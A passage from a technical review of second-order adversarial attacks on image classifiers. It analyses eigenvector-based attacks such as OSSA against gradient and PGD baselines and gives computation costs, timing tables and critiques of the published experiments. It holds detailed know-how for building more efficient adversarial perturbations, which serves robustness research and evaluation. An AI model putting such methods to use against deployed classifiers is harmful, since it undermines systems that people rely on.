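When λ_i is zero, the component is amγ_i. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, derive this formula and its limit for very small steps, γ_i (exp(βλ_i) − 1)/λ_i, where β = am is the total step size. Many steps give more weight to components with large eigenvalues, whereas one step weights all components equally. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also prove that δᵀHδ is at least as large for the multi-step perturbation in this limit as for a single gradient step of the same length.

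The strength of the effect depends on the size of the gradient. For example, if the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.09 and the gradient has equal components along the two eigenvectors, a single gradient step points 45 degrees away from the top eigenvector. If the perturbation instead grows to length 0.5 by ascent in very small steps, the angle is 23 degrees when each gradient component is 0.1, but only 1 degree when each is 0.001, because a weaker gradient requires a much larger β to cover the same distance. A multi-step attack can therefore end up closer to the top eigenvector when the prediction is confident and the gradient is small.

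PGD under an l2 budget usually rescales each gradient to a fixed length. For very small steps, this changes how fast the perturbation grows but not the path it follows. Once the perturbation reaches the edge of the budget, projection keeps its length fixed while its direction continues to turn. If H has no negative eigenvalues and the gradient has some component along the top eigenvector, PGD on a quadratic loss can converge only to the solution of the combined problem. OSSA and l2 PGD therefore approach the same direction when the budget is large and the second-order approximation holds.

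This analysis fits the sign steps of l-infinity PGD less well. Zhang, Wang and colleagues treat a sign step as a rough approximation to a gradient step, but a sign step moves every pixel by the same amount, however small that pixel's gradient. It is therefore only a plausible guess that these attacks also tend towards the top eigenvectors.

Gradient ascent also fails in the hard case. In the two-input example, ascent from the exact image never leaves the gradient axis. A random start fixes this, because any initial offset along the top eigenvector grows exponentially. An offset of 0.001 becomes about 0.04 by the time the perturbation has moved 0.5 along the gradient, and it keeps growing at the edge of the budget.

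On a quadratic loss, m steps of ascent produce a vector in the span of g, Hg and so on up to H^{m−1}g. Lanczos iteration started from g searches this same Krylov subspace, so after m Hessian-vector products its solution of the combined problem is at least as good. On a real network, PGD has the advantage of computing each gradient at the image's new position, so it responds when the step crosses into another linear region or when the probabilities change. A one-step attack uses derivatives at the original image for the whole distance.

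*Canonical foliations of neural networks* (2022) proposes a compromise, the two-step spectral attack. The attack measures distance between images with F, which changes from point to point, so the path to follow is generally curved. It approximates that path with two straight segments and uses the curvature of the space to correct the direction of the second.

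## Measured cost and accuracy against full eigen-decomposition

Most of the running time of a one-step spectral attack goes into finding the top eigenvector. Lanczos finds it much faster than a full decomposition of the d-by-d matrix. But when there are few classes, a K-by-K matrix gives the exact top eigenvector of F with even less work. Lanczos is better when there are hundreds of classes, or when the attacker wants the eigenvector of H in a network where H differs from F.

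### The 2018 timings of OSSA

Zhao and colleagues timed OSSA with five ways of finding the eigenvector. The times are in seconds.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Full eigen-decomposition | 1.49 | intractable |
| Lanczos | 0.30 | 58.63 |
| Lanczos with class sampling | 0.15 | 7.23 |
| Power iteration | 0.28 | 47.79 |
| Power iteration with class sampling | 0.25 | 3.15 |

On CIFAR-10, Lanczos took a fifth as long as the full decomposition. On ImageNet it took nearly a minute, which is very slow for an attack that competes with a single gradient step.

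Power iteration was faster than Lanczos in three of the four comparisons, although the difference on CIFAR-10 without sampling (0.28 against 0.30) is within the reported variation. This result is surprising because Lanczos should need fewer products to reach the same accuracy. Perhaps the two methods ran to different tolerances, or the restarted Lanczos routine had more overhead. Or perhaps the top eigenvalue was so much larger than the second on most images that both methods finished after a few products. The table doesn't list the number of products or the stopping rule, so we can't tell from it which explanation is correct.

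More seriously, the table also gives no error for the eigenvector. Stopping any iterative method early can make it look fast, and the three-class example showed that the eigenvalue can be nearly right while the direction is still several degrees off. The table also doesn't list the hardware or the number of images per run, so the ratios within a column are more informative than the times in seconds.

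### What class sampling does to the eigenvector

Class sampling estimates F by averaging over S random draws from the predicted probabilities p, where S is about a fifth of K, instead of summing over all K class gradients g_k:

F̂ = (1/S) Σ_s g_{k_s} g_{k_s}ᵀ

where k_s is the class drawn at draw s. Zhao and colleagues use the alias method, which builds a lookup table once per image and then makes each draw in constant time, however many classes there are. On average F̂ equals F, but the top eigenvector of a single F̂ can be far from that of F.

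Suppose an ImageNet classifier gives its top class a probability of 0.99. On average, only two of the 200 draws land on any other class, and 13% of the time all 200 land on the top class. At a probability of 0.999, this happens 82% of the time. When every draw lands on the top class, F̂ is g₁g₁ᵀ, whose only eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue points along g₁. For a correctly classified image, g₁ is the loss gradient, so OSSA with class sampling then becomes an ordinary l2 gradient step.

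A few draws of rival classes do not necessarily improve the estimate. In the idealised case with orthonormal logit gradients and equally likely rivals, the true top eigenvector is parallel to the gradient. At a confidence of 0.99, a sample of 200 draws gives exactly the right direction if it contains no rivals. The direction is about 45 degrees off if the sample contains one rival, because the estimate then includes only that rival, and about 35 degrees off if it contains two different rivals. At a confidence of 0.5, about 100 of the 200 draws are rivals and the error falls to 5–6 degrees.

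Zhao and colleagues report that sampling did not make their method less effective. The eigenvector could still have had a large error, since the gradient is also a good attack direction. They used sampling only for ImageNet, so some of OSSA's ImageNet perturbations may have been close to gradient steps.

On ImageNet, sampling made Lanczos 8 times faster and power iteration 15 times faster, although it reduced the number of terms in the sum only fivefold. Repeated draws may explain the extra speedup, because 200 draws that land on only three or four distinct classes require only three or four gradients. On CIFAR-10 the method makes two draws, and at a confidence of 0.9 both land on the top class 81% of the time.

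### The exact eigenvector from K class gradients

Because F is a sum of only K outer products, an attacker can find its eigenvectors without sampling, iteration or a d-by-d matrix. Let G be the d-by-K matrix whose column k is √p_k g_k. Then

F = Σ_k p_k g_k g_kᵀ = GGᵀ

Reversing the order of the product gives the class Gram matrix, which is only K by K:

B = GᵀG, with entries B_ij = √(p_i p_j) g_iᵀg_j

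Suppose v is a unit eigenvector of B with a nonzero eigenvalue λ, so that GᵀGv = λv. Multiplying both sides by G gives

GGᵀ(Gv) = λ(Gv)

The vector Gv is therefore an eigenvector of F with the same eigenvalue. Its squared length is vᵀGᵀGv = λ, so the unit eigenvector is u = Gv/√λ. The same argument with G and Gᵀ exchanged shows that every nonzero eigenvalue of F is also an eigenvalue of B, so choosing v for the largest eigenvalue of B gives the top eigenvector of F.

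In the three-class example, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and orthonormal logit gradients, the class Gram matrix is

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | 0.156 | −0.187 | −0.059 |
| Class 2 | −0.187 | 0.258 | 0.010 |
| Class 3 | −0.059 | 0.010 | 0.126 |

This matrix has eigenvalues 0.4075, 0.1325 and 0, as before. Its top eigenvector is (0.61, −0.78, −0.16). Multiplying it by G and dividing by √0.4075 gives (0.74, −0.67, −0.08) or its negative, the direction found earlier. The example has only three dimensions that matter, so this matrix is no smaller than A. For a CIFAR-10 image, the same calculation replaces a 3,072-row matrix with a 10-row one.

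Zhang and colleagues and Wei and colleagues both use this matrix in their 2026 papers, the first to measure the top eigenvalue and the second to generate training perturbations. Both papers list the same costs:

| | Class Gram matrix | Direct decomposition of F |
|---|---|---|
| Time | O(dK² + K³) | O(Kd² + d³) |
| Memory | O(dK) | O(d²) |

The dK² term comes from the inner products between class gradients, and the K³ term comes from decomposing B. Ignoring constant factors, using the class Gram matrix takes about 94,000 times fewer operations than direct decomposition for CIFAR-10 and about 23,000 times fewer for ImageNet.

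These formulas leave out computing the class gradients, which takes most of the time in a large network. For ImageNet, dK² is about 150 billion operations, while 1,000 backward passes at several billion operations each come to several trillion. Wei and colleagues compute 200 gradients per image on Tiny-ImageNet, one for each class, whereas a twenty-step PGD attack needs 20. Their algorithm sums over every class, so F has no sampling noise for a fixed image and network, although they suggest that the large number of classes makes their estimate of F noisier on Tiny-ImageNet. Rounding errors and nearly equal eigenvalues could still make the computed eigenvector unreliable.

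Singla and colleagues use a related decomposition, starting from the logit Jacobian J. They factor the softmax matrix A as LLᵀ, with L triangular, so that H = (JᵀL)(JᵀL)ᵀ in a ReLU network. They then decompose the K-by-K matrix LᵀJJᵀL and map its eigenvectors back in the same way. A always has a zero eigenvalue, which rounding can make slightly negative, and a standard Cholesky routine then stops with an error. The class Gram matrix avoids this problem because it does not require factoring A.

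Their whole calculation took about 4.2 seconds for an ImageNet input and a ResNet-50 on an NVIDIA GTX 1080 Ti. This is close to the 3.15 seconds that Zhao and colleagues list for power iteration with sampling, although the hardware and networks may differ. Full decomposition, described as "intractable" in 2018, was therefore practical a year later, once the program no longer built the d-by-d matrix.

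### Solving the small problem

Zhang and colleagues timed three ways of finding the top eigenvalue once the class gradients are available. They used random matrices with d = 100,000 in place of real gradients and ran the two approximate methods for 1,000 iterations or samples. One of these, which they call Hutchinson's algorithm, draws random vectors z, computes zᵀBz/zᵀz for each and keeps the largest value. The last column gives this algorithm's error in a separate test with 1,000 samples and d = 10,000.

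| Classes | Direct decomposition | Power iteration | Random vectors | Error with random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0016 s | 0.0136 s | 0.2988 s | 14% |
| 100 | 0.0070 s | 0.0233 s | 0.0265 s | 61% |
| 1,000 | 0.2649 s | 0.1964 s | 0.1378 s | 74% |
| 10,000 | 30.3 s | 1.35 s | 1.28 s | not listed |

The random-vector method is a poor choice when the number of classes is very large, although Zhang and colleagues recommend it for that case. At 1,000 classes, it is an eighth of a second faster than direct decomposition, but its eigenvalue error is 74% by their own figures. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly orthogonal to the top eigenvector, and unlike power iteration, the method never improves a vector after drawing it, so the best vector in the sample is no use as an attack direction.

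Direct decomposition takes about a quarter of a second with 1,000 classes, so an ImageNet attacker has little reason to approximate at this stage. With 10,000 classes it takes 30 seconds, so power iteration or Lanczos on the small matrix makes more sense.

Zhang and colleagues start power iteration from the gradient of the most probable class and stop when the eigenvalue estimate changes by less than a set fraction. This rule is reasonable for measuring an eigenvalue, but it can stop before the direction has converged. In the earlier example of a vector halfway between eigenvectors with eigenvalues 1 and 0.99, another step changes the eigenvalue estimate by only 0.005%, so a threshold of 0.01% would stop the iteration with the vector still about halfway between the two.

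### When Lanczos still pays

A count of gradients gives a rough break-even point between Lanczos and the class Gram matrix. This is a derivation, not a timing. The class Gram matrix needs K gradients, or K − 1 if the program recovers the last one from the identity Σ_k p_k g_k = 0. Lanczos with m products needs about cm gradients, where c is the cost of one product in gradients. It therefore uses fewer gradients when

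cm < K

The value of c is between 1 and 2 for products with F that use one forward and one backward pass, and between 2 and 5 for Hessian-vector products in the standard software discussed earlier. With 20 products, the break-even point is therefore 20 to 40 classes for F and 40 to 100 for the Hessian. The table assumes products with F and single-precision storage.

| | CIFAR-10, K = 10 | CIFAR-100, K = 100 | ImageNet, K = 1,000 |
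|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients for the class Gram matrix | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Lanczos products | 9 | 20 | 20 |
| Equivalent gradients for Lanczos | 9–18 | 20–40 | 20–40 |
| Memory for class gradients | 0.12 MB | 1.2 MB | 602 MB |
| Memory for Lanczos basis | 0.11 MB | 0.25 MB | 12 MB |

On CIFAR-10, Lanczos doesn't save enough computation to be worthwhile. Starting from the gradient, it reaches the exact eigenvector within nine Hessian-vector products, which take at least as much computation as nine gradients. Stopping after four or five products would save a few gradients at most but leave the direction uncertain. The class Gram matrix gives the exact eigenvector using half as many gradients as a twenty-step PGD attack.

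On ImageNet, 20 Lanczos products need 25 to 50 times fewer gradients than the class Gram matrix. For an image with closely spaced eigenvalues, even 100 products would need 5 to 10 times fewer. Lanczos would also use less memory, with a batch of 128 images needing 1.5 GB for the Lanczos vectors compared with 77 GB for the class gradients. An attacker using the class Gram matrix would therefore have to process only a few images at a time.

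Running time depends on how much of the work can run in parallel, as well as on the number of gradients. The K class gradients of an image share one forward pass and are independent, so a graphics card can compute many at once. Lanczos products for one image must run in sequence because each starts from the result of the last, so Lanczos can use the card fully only by processing many images together. For a single image, the class Gram matrix may therefore be faster than Lanczos even with well over 40 classes.

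The gradient for the true label is one of the K gradients, so choosing the sign of the top eigenvector takes no further pass through the network. The class Gram matrix also gives every other eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue. In a ReLU network, an attacker needs only the gradient and these eigenvectors to solve the combined problem from the previous section exactly, including the hard case where Lanczos started from the gradient fails.

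All of this assumes the attacker wants the eigenvector of F, which the class Gram matrix gives exactly for any differentiable softmax classifier, including a vision transformer. When H differs from F, no set of K gradients gives the eigenvectors of H, because the second term of H contains second derivatives of the logits. Building H column by column takes d Hessian-vector products, or 3,072 for a CIFAR image, so a Lanczos run of 20 or 50 products is far quicker. The top eigenvector of F, with a little random noise added, is a natural start vector because it is likely to be close to the top eigenvector of H when the second term is small.

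Lanczos is also the better choice for language models in at least one setting. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) study activation steering, which adds a vector to a model's internal activations to change its behaviour. They compute the Hessian of a next-token loss with respect to that vector, which has 3,584 or 4,096 entries. The classes here are the tens of thousands of tokens in the model's vocabulary, so the class Gram matrix would be larger than the Hessian. It would also miss part of the curvature, because their formula for the Hessian contains the same second term as H does in a smooth image classifier.

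### Run times beside ordinary attacks

Zhang and colleagues also timed the computation of the spectral norm of F, its top eigenvalue, alongside two ordinary attacks and CLEVER, a robustness score based on gradient norms near the input. They averaged five runs on 500 CIFAR-100 images, using adversarially trained networks. The paper gives no unit for the times, so only their ratios are informative.

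| Method | ResNet-18 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| CLEVER | 24.65 | 41.19 |
| Carlini-Wagner attack, 20 steps | 96.12 | 172.08 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 83.48 | 233.70 |
| Spectral norm of F, from gradients | 267.13 | 309.73 |
| Spectral norm of F, from outputs only | 66.16 | 379.22 |

The gradient-based calculation took 3.2 times as long as PGD on the ResNet and 1.3 times as long on the vision transformer. With 100 classes, it needs five times as many gradients as twenty-step PGD, but the ratios could be this low if the gradients share a forward pass and run in batches. Zhang and colleagues say that limited GPU memory forced them to split large batches, which slowed the calculation.

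The times in the table depend partly on how well each program uses the hardware. Under the paper's settings, CLEVER samples 100 points around each image and PGD takes 20 steps, yet CLEVER took less than a third of PGD's time on both networks. By gradient count, a Lanczos run with 20 products of F should take about one to two times as long as twenty-step PGD, but differences in batching this large could easily affect the time more than the gradient count does.

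The version that uses only outputs estimates the slopes of the log-probabilities from small changes to the image in random directions. It was four times as fast as the gradient-based version on the ResNet, but its estimates of the top eigenvalue were much too low. They averaged 0.0032 instead of 0.73 on CIFAR-100, and 0.0056 instead of 5.95 on a set of chest X-rays. The cause is the same as in the test with random matrices, but here the random vectors are even further from the top eigenvector because they have d entries instead of K.

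### Eigenvector stability and solver settings

Recent measurements of eigenvector accuracy come mostly from the weight Hessian. *Hessian Surgery* (Vigna and Bontemps, 2026) ran ten fully reorthogonalised Lanczos steps on a ResNet-50 with 23.6 million weights, trained on CIFAR-10. It estimated the Hessian from batches of 64 to 512 images and compared the nine leading eigenvectors with those from the largest batch. Each cosine in the table compares an eigenvector with a similar one from the largest batch, even if their ranks differ.

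| Images in batch | Top eigenvalue | Mean cosine with reference | Mean angle between nine-dimensional subspaces | One product | Full Lanczos run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 898 | 0.52 | 35° | 5.5 s | 97 s |
| 128 | 640 | 0.64 | 24° | 6.3 s | 126 s |
| 256 | 463 | 0.80 | 14° | 9.3 s | 174 s |
| 512 | 522 | reference | reference | 12.7 s | 261 s |

Even with 256 images, the cosine for an individual eigenvector was 0.80, an angle of 37 degrees. The space spanned by all nine eigenvectors was more stable. When Vigna and Bontemps compared the eigenvectors strictly by rank, the mean cosine with 64 images fell from 0.52 to 0.29, so some had swapped ranks.

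They attribute the instability to the choice of images and not to Lanczos iteration. This is plausible, since they used the same start vector throughout, but every run had only ten steps, so incomplete convergence could also be a cause. In another run, also with 128 images and ten steps, the ninth eigenvalue came out near zero instead of 56. Repeating the runs with 20 or 30 steps on a fixed batch would separate the two sources of error.

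Batch noise does not affect an attacker, because the input Hessian belongs to one image and, with dropout switched off, every product uses the same matrix. Class sampling introduces similar noise, because a different draw of classes gives a different F̂. Eigenvectors with similar eigenvalues can also still swap, as they can in any symmetric matrix.

Counting Hessian-vector products can underestimate the run time. Vigna and Bontemps predict about 50 seconds for ten products with 128 images, at roughly 5 seconds each. The measured run took 126 seconds, twice the 63 seconds that ten products would take at the measured 6.3 seconds each. These are CPU timings for vectors with 23.6 million entries, so the overhead may be quite different for an image with 150,528 entries, but a real attack could still take noticeably longer than its products alone.

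Marjankowska and colleagues used SciPy's `eigsh` to find the top three eigenvectors of the weight Hessian in small networks trained on images of digits and clothing. They set the tolerance to 0.001 for most runs, but used machine precision when the gap between eigenvalues fell below 0.001 or when they computed the top fifteen. They warn that eigenvectors may be unreliable when their eigenvalues are closer together than the tolerance.

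For the input Hessian, an attacker should judge the gap between the top two eigenvalues relative to the top eigenvalue. An image whose top eigenvalue is 0.00001 cannot have an absolute gap of 0.001, but its top eigenvector may still be well defined. On CIFAR-10, an attacker can check the Lanczos estimate directly against an exact eigenvector computed from the class Gram matrix, which takes ten gradients.

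Azizi and colleagues used 40 Lanczos steps with full reorthogonalisation on the activations of three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They approximated each Hessian-vector product with gradients at two points, 0.01 on either side of the current vector, and averaged over 12 prompts. Each layer needed 40 × 2 × 12 = 960 gradients and took about 40 seconds on an NVIDIA A6000, or about 0.04 seconds per gradient. The same procedure on a single image would need only 80 gradients, because it wouldn't average over multiple inputs.

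The 40 steps and full reorthogonalisation would also suit an image attack, but two other settings need changing. Azizi and colleagues rank eigenvectors by the absolute value of the eigenvalue, whereas an attacker needs the eigenvector with the largest positive eigenvalue. For a ReLU classifier, finite differences with a step of 0.01 may cross a kink, so exact Hessian-vector products or products with F are safer.

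## Attack experiments: curvature directions against gradients

In tests by Zhao and colleagues, OSSA fooled undefended networks with shorter perturbations than a single gradient step needed, by 15% on MNIST (28x28 greyscale images of handwritten digits), 5% on CIFAR-10 and 2% on ImageNet. Yao and colleagues found that attacks using the inverse of the Hessian did worse than plain gradient attacks, but those attacks give the top eigenvector less weight than the gradient does. There seems to be no published comparison of an eigenvector attack with PGD or AutoAttack at equal compute.

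### OSSA against a single gradient step

Zhao and colleagues attacked LeNet-5 on MNIST, a shortened VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and a pretrained ResNet-152 on ImageNet. They used a binary search to find the shortest perturbation that fooled the network, once along the gradient and once along the top eigenvector of F. Lengths are l2 norms, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

| | Mean shortest perturbation, gradient | Mean shortest perturbation, OSSA | Fooling rate, gradient | Fooling rate, OSSA |
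|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.11 | 1.80 | 94.98% | 95.68% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.11 | 1.06 | 95.21% | 97.85% |
| ImageNet | 0.48 | 0.47 | 100% | 100% |

Both attacks need long perturbations on the smaller images. Their average lengths on CIFAR-10 are more than twice the usual l2 budget of 0.5. On ImageNet, a perturbation of length 0.47 changes a typical pixel value by about 0.0012, or a third of one step on the 0 to 255 scale. OSSA needed a fixed length of 2.1 on MNIST, 1.4 on CIFAR-10 and 0.7 on ImageNet to fool 90% of images.

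On CIFAR-10, OSSA failed on 2.15% of images and the gradient step failed on 4.79%. If the test used all 10,000 test images, this difference is too large to come from the choice of images. The paper doesn't report variation across training runs, so the difference could still be specific to one trained network.

The CIFAR-10 lengths are harder to interpret because Zhao and colleagues don't explain how failures enter the average. For a related plot, they searched lengths from 0 to 6. If each failure counted as 6 in the table too, the average over fooled images would be 0.86 for the gradient and 0.95 for OSSA, so the gradient would do better. If the average leaves failures out, OSSA's figure probably includes more of the difficult images, and the table understates its advantage. On MNIST, OSSA stays about 15% ahead whether failures count as 6 or are left out.

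OSSA also uses more information than the gradient step. On CIFAR-10 it needs the gradients for all ten classes, or a similar amount of computation with Lanczos. An attacker with those ten gradients could instead estimate the distance to each decision boundary and step towards the nearest, which the DeepFool attack does repeatedly. Zhao and colleagues cite DeepFool but don't include it in the comparison, so some of OSSA's advantage may come from the extra gradients rather than the eigenvector.

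### Why the advantage might shrink

The near-tie on ImageNet fits the alignment theorem of Singla and colleagues, who proved that the top eigenvector approaches the gradient when there are many classes and the prediction is confident. Zhao and colleagues did not measure the angle between the two directions, so this explanation is an inference.

The theorem does not explain the drop from 15% on MNIST to 5% on CIFAR-10. Both datasets have ten classes, and networks are usually more confident on MNIST, so the theorem would predict a smaller advantage there.

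Class sampling, which Zhao and colleagues used only on ImageNet, could explain the result just as well, because it can turn OSSA into an ordinary gradient step. The two attacks could then have nearly the same average even if the true top eigenvector were far from the gradient.

The length of the perturbations may matter too. For short enough steps the gradient is always the better direction, and the eigenvector's advantage grows with step length. MNIST needed the longest steps and ImageNet the shortest, which matches the order of OSSA's advantages. However, the length at which the eigenvector becomes better than the gradient depends on the slope and curvature of each network's loss, which the paper doesn't list together.

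On MNIST, rounding may also have weakened the gradient attack, because in single precision the loss's derivative with respect to the true logit can round to zero while the other derivatives stay accurate. If the logit gradients are orthonormal and there is one rival class, the computed gradient raises the rival's logit without lowering the true one, and the step to the decision boundary is 1.41 times as long as with the exact gradient. The class gradients in OSSA largely avoid this error. The error affects only extremely confident predictions, and the paper doesn't give the margins of its LeNet-5.

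### Iterated attacks and transfer between models

Zhao and colleagues also ran an iterated OSSA, which recomputes the top eigenvector after each small step, and compared it with repeated gradient steps. They plot the fooling rate against the number of iterations and write that their method quickly reaches a high rate. The step size is uncertain because the text gives 0.05, while the plot's caption gives 0.05 for MNIST, 0.025 for CIFAR-10 and 0.0125 for ImageNet.

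Comparing the attacks at equal iteration counts favours OSSA, because each of its iterations uses more compute. On CIFAR-10, ten OSSA iterations with exact eigenvectors take 100 class gradients, while ten gradient steps take ten. With the same compute, the gradient attack could take ten times as many steps or restart from ten random points.

The transfer test applied perturbations made on one MNIST network to another. Two of the four networks, marked "adv" in the table, had adversarial training with single gradient steps. The numbers in the table are OSSA's fooling rates.

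| Made on | Tested on LeNet | Tested on VGG | Tested on LeNet-adv | Tested on VGG-adv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 100% | 53.64% | 27.92% | 15.06% |
| VGG | 62.02% | 100% | 17.83% | 29.24% |
| LeNet-adv | 88.49% | 76.93% | 100% | 94.15% |
| VGG-adv | 82.20% | 74.45% | 90.04% | 100% |

Perturbations made on ordinary networks fooled the adversarially trained ones 22.5% of the time on average. Perturbations made on the adversarially trained networks fooled the ordinary ones 80.5% of the time on average. Zhao and colleagues call this surprising and leave the reason for further work. Perhaps adversarial training removes sensitivities specific to one network, so that the remaining top eigenvector changes features that all four networks use.

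Zhao and colleagues also replaced every ReLU in the adversarially trained networks with an ELU, which is linear for positive inputs and levels off smoothly for negative ones. The asymmetry could therefore come from the adversarial training, the activation function or both. Testing ELU networks without adversarial training, and ReLU networks with it, would separate the two causes.

The 100% figures on the diagonal are also hard to reconcile with the first experiment, where OSSA needed a length of 2.1 to fool 90% of MNIST images. The budget here was smaller, at ε = 2.0. The transfer test may have kept only the perturbations that fooled the network they were made on. The off-diagonal figures would then be transfer rates among successful attacks, which are usually higher than rates over all images. The table shows that OSSA perturbations can transfer, but not that they transfer better than gradient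 perturbations, because it has no results for gradient steps.

### Adding a second spectral step

*Canonical foliations of neural networks* extends OSSA to two steps. The first step follows the top eigenvector of F at the original image and uses part of the budget. The second is meant to maximize the quadratic form of F at the new point while keeping the total displacement within the budget.

*Canonical foliations of neural networks* derives a formula for the second step that uses the curvature of the space at the original image to predict how F changes along the first step. Its first experiment instead uses a simpler version that recomputes F after the first step and follows the new top eigenvector. This is the iterated OSSA of Zhao and colleagues, stopped after two steps.

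That experiment uses a small network with two inputs and eight hidden units, trained on the exclusive-or function, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. The first step uses 60% of the budget, and budgets range from 0 to 0.5. On 5,000 random points in the unit square, the two-step attack raised the peak fooling rate by about half a percentage point, or about 25 of the 5,000 points. Near the centre of the square, where the curvature is greatest, the gain was almost one percentage point.

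With only two classes, the top eigenvector of F always lies along the gradient. The exclusive-or experiment therefore compares one gradient step with two. It shows that recomputing the direction helps, but it can't show any advantage of eigenvectors over gradients.

The second experiment used a four-layer ReLU network on MNIST, with l2 budgets from 0 to 10. The two-step attack fooled more images than OSSA, though the paper gives the size of the gain only in plots. The gain was small at low budgets, where a straight line is already a good approximation, and larger at intermediate ones. At the highest budgets, the approximations behind both attacks break down. A typical MNIST digit has an l2 norm of about 9, so a budget of 10 is enough to erase it.

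OSSA is the only baseline in either experiment. A two-step attack should at least be compared with a two-step gradient attack, because repeated gradient steps also work much better than a single step.

### Why inverse-Hessian attacks did worse

Yao and colleagues instead solved Hδ = g approximately for δ, which gives the inverse-Hessian direction H⁻¹g. They then either rescaled it to the l2 budget or took its signs for the l-infinity budget. The table gives the accuracy of two small convolutional networks under each attack, so lower figures mean stronger attacks.

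| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.32% | 79.46% |
| Gradient, l2 | 14.32% | 12.37% |
| Inverse Hessian, l2 | 33.21% | 22.93% |
| Sign of gradient, one step | 60.37% | 15.25% |
| Sign of inverse-Hessian direction | 82.04% | 29.64% |
| Sign of gradient, ten steps | 77.27% | 4.46% |

The gradient attack was stronger in all four pairs. Yao and colleagues write that the second-order attack "looks well for MNIST", but by their figures it was weaker there too. They report repeating all their experiments at least three times with consistent findings.

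The attacks in each pair had the same budget. For MNIST it was 2.8 in l2 and 0.1 in l-infinity, and for CIFAR-10 it was 1.2 and 0.02. The two MNIST budgets also agree with each other, because changing all 784 pixels by 0.1 gives an l2 norm of exactly 2.8. The inverse-Hessian attacks were therefore weaker because of the direction of their perturbations rather than the size.

This direction is a Newton step, which optimisers use to find the bottom of a bowl-shaped function. The step −H⁻¹g leads to the bottom of a quadratic bowl, so H⁻¹g points directly away from it. In terms of the eigenvectors u_i and the gradient components γ_i,

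H⁻¹g = Σ_i (γ_i/λ_i) u_i

Each component is divided by its eigenvalue, so the top eigenvector loses the most weight. The best step on an l2 sphere divides by μ − λ_i instead, where μ ≥ λ₁, so it gives the top eigenvector extra weight.

The bowl from the background section, with eigenvalues 9 and 1, shows the difference at a point where the gradient has a component of 1 along each eigenvector. The table lists the direction of each step and the rise in loss for a step of length 0.5.

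| Step | Angle from the top eigenvector | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Top eigenvector | 0° | 1.63 |
| Gradient | 45° | 1.33 |
| Inverse Hessian | 84° | 0.69 |

The failure of the inverse-Hessian attack is therefore not evidence against OSSA. If anything, supporters of spectral attacks would expect an attack to weaken when weight is moved away from the top eigenvector.

Yao and colleagues offer a numerical explanation. The input Hessian of their CIFAR-10 network has rank at most ten, so it has no inverse, which they say causes problems for their conjugate gradient solver. They plan to design better preconditioners to make the equation easier to solve. Numerical error may well have contributed, but an exact solution would still give the top eigenvector too little weight. They also suggest that the most effective attack would move towards the decision boundary instead of just maximising the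 loss.

The ten-step attack on MNIST is a doubtful baseline. It left accuracy at 77.27%, while a single step of the same kind reduced it to 60.37%. A well-tuned ten-step attack should be at least as strong as a single step that uses the full budget. The steps may have been too short, but the paper doesn't give their size.

Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *LP-BFGS Attack*, tested a related method on larger images. Their attack approximates the inverse Hessian from the gradients at successive steps, and it changes only a small set of pixel values so that the approximation fits in memory. They compared it with the Carlini-Wagner attack, which uses gradients alone, on a ResNet-34 trained on ImageNet. Both attacks could change the same 1,000 pixel values.

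With the same loss function, the inverse-Hessian method succeeded on 83.87% of images with an average l2 norm of 2.69, and the gradient method succeeded on 96.17% with a norm of 1.86. Switching the inverse-Hessian method to the cross-entropy loss raised its success rate to 97.60%, but the norm rose to 12.75 and the attack took four times as long as Carlini-Wagner. The inverse-Hessian method is another Newton-type method, so these results don't test the top eigenvector either.

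An attacker can add the Hessian term to the gradient term, as in the combined problem, instead of inverting the Hessian. The exact Hessian of a ReLU network misses the effect of nearby kinks. Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothHess*, include this effect by averaging the network's output over random noise around the image and estimating the Hessian of the smoothed function from gradients alone. Together with the smoothed gradient, this Hessian gives a second-order approximation to the network around the image. They developed the method to measure how input features interact, but an attacker could use the approximation to choose a step.

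### Weak baselines

On some networks, beating a single gradient step is weak evidence of a strong attack. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) studies catastrophic overfitting, a failure that can occur when adversarial training uses single gradient steps. Accuracy under PGD falls to almost zero within a few epochs, while accuracy under the single-step attack rises, sometimes above accuracy on clean images. The network has learned to resist the particular perturbations it saw in training.

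Step length also matters. One network trained with a budget of 8/255 kept high accuracy against a sign step of 6/255, but its accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255. Almost any attack that moves to a different point could beat the training step on such a network. The adversarially trained MNIST networks of Zhao and colleagues were also trained with single gradient steps, so a comparison on them would need PGD as a check. The training method in *SORA* uses curvature only to set the step length and takes the direction from the gradient's signs.

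Undefended networks cause a different problem, because nearly every attack works on them. On ImageNet, OSSA and the gradient step both succeeded on every image, and the only measurable difference was 0.01 in average length. The OSSA experiments also used old architectures, the newest of which, ResNet-152, dates from 2015. Zhao and colleagues used a stronger, optimisation-based attack to test their detector, but left it out of the table that compares OSSA with the gradient step.

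Yu and colleagues recount that many earlier defences looked robust only because they were tested with attacks that were too weak, and that AutoAttack became a standard in response. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of OSSA with AutoAttack, or a test of an eigenvector attack on a vision transformer or another current image classifier.

Johnson and Rim (2026) make the nearest comparison with AutoAttack in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*. They calculate a few sensitive input directions from a ReLU network's weights and its pattern of active units. These directions are not eigenvectors of F, but like the top eigenvector of F, they do not depend on the true label.

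The attack experiments used an MNIST network with 99.48% clean accuracy and a budget of 10% of each image's l2 norm. AutoAttack had a 28.01% success rate within this budget. Steps along the sensitive directions reached 7.79%, but only with lengths up to three times the budget. Within the budget, their success rate was at most 1.08%, based on the separate figures for each length. Random directions reached 1.88%, also with up to three times the budget.

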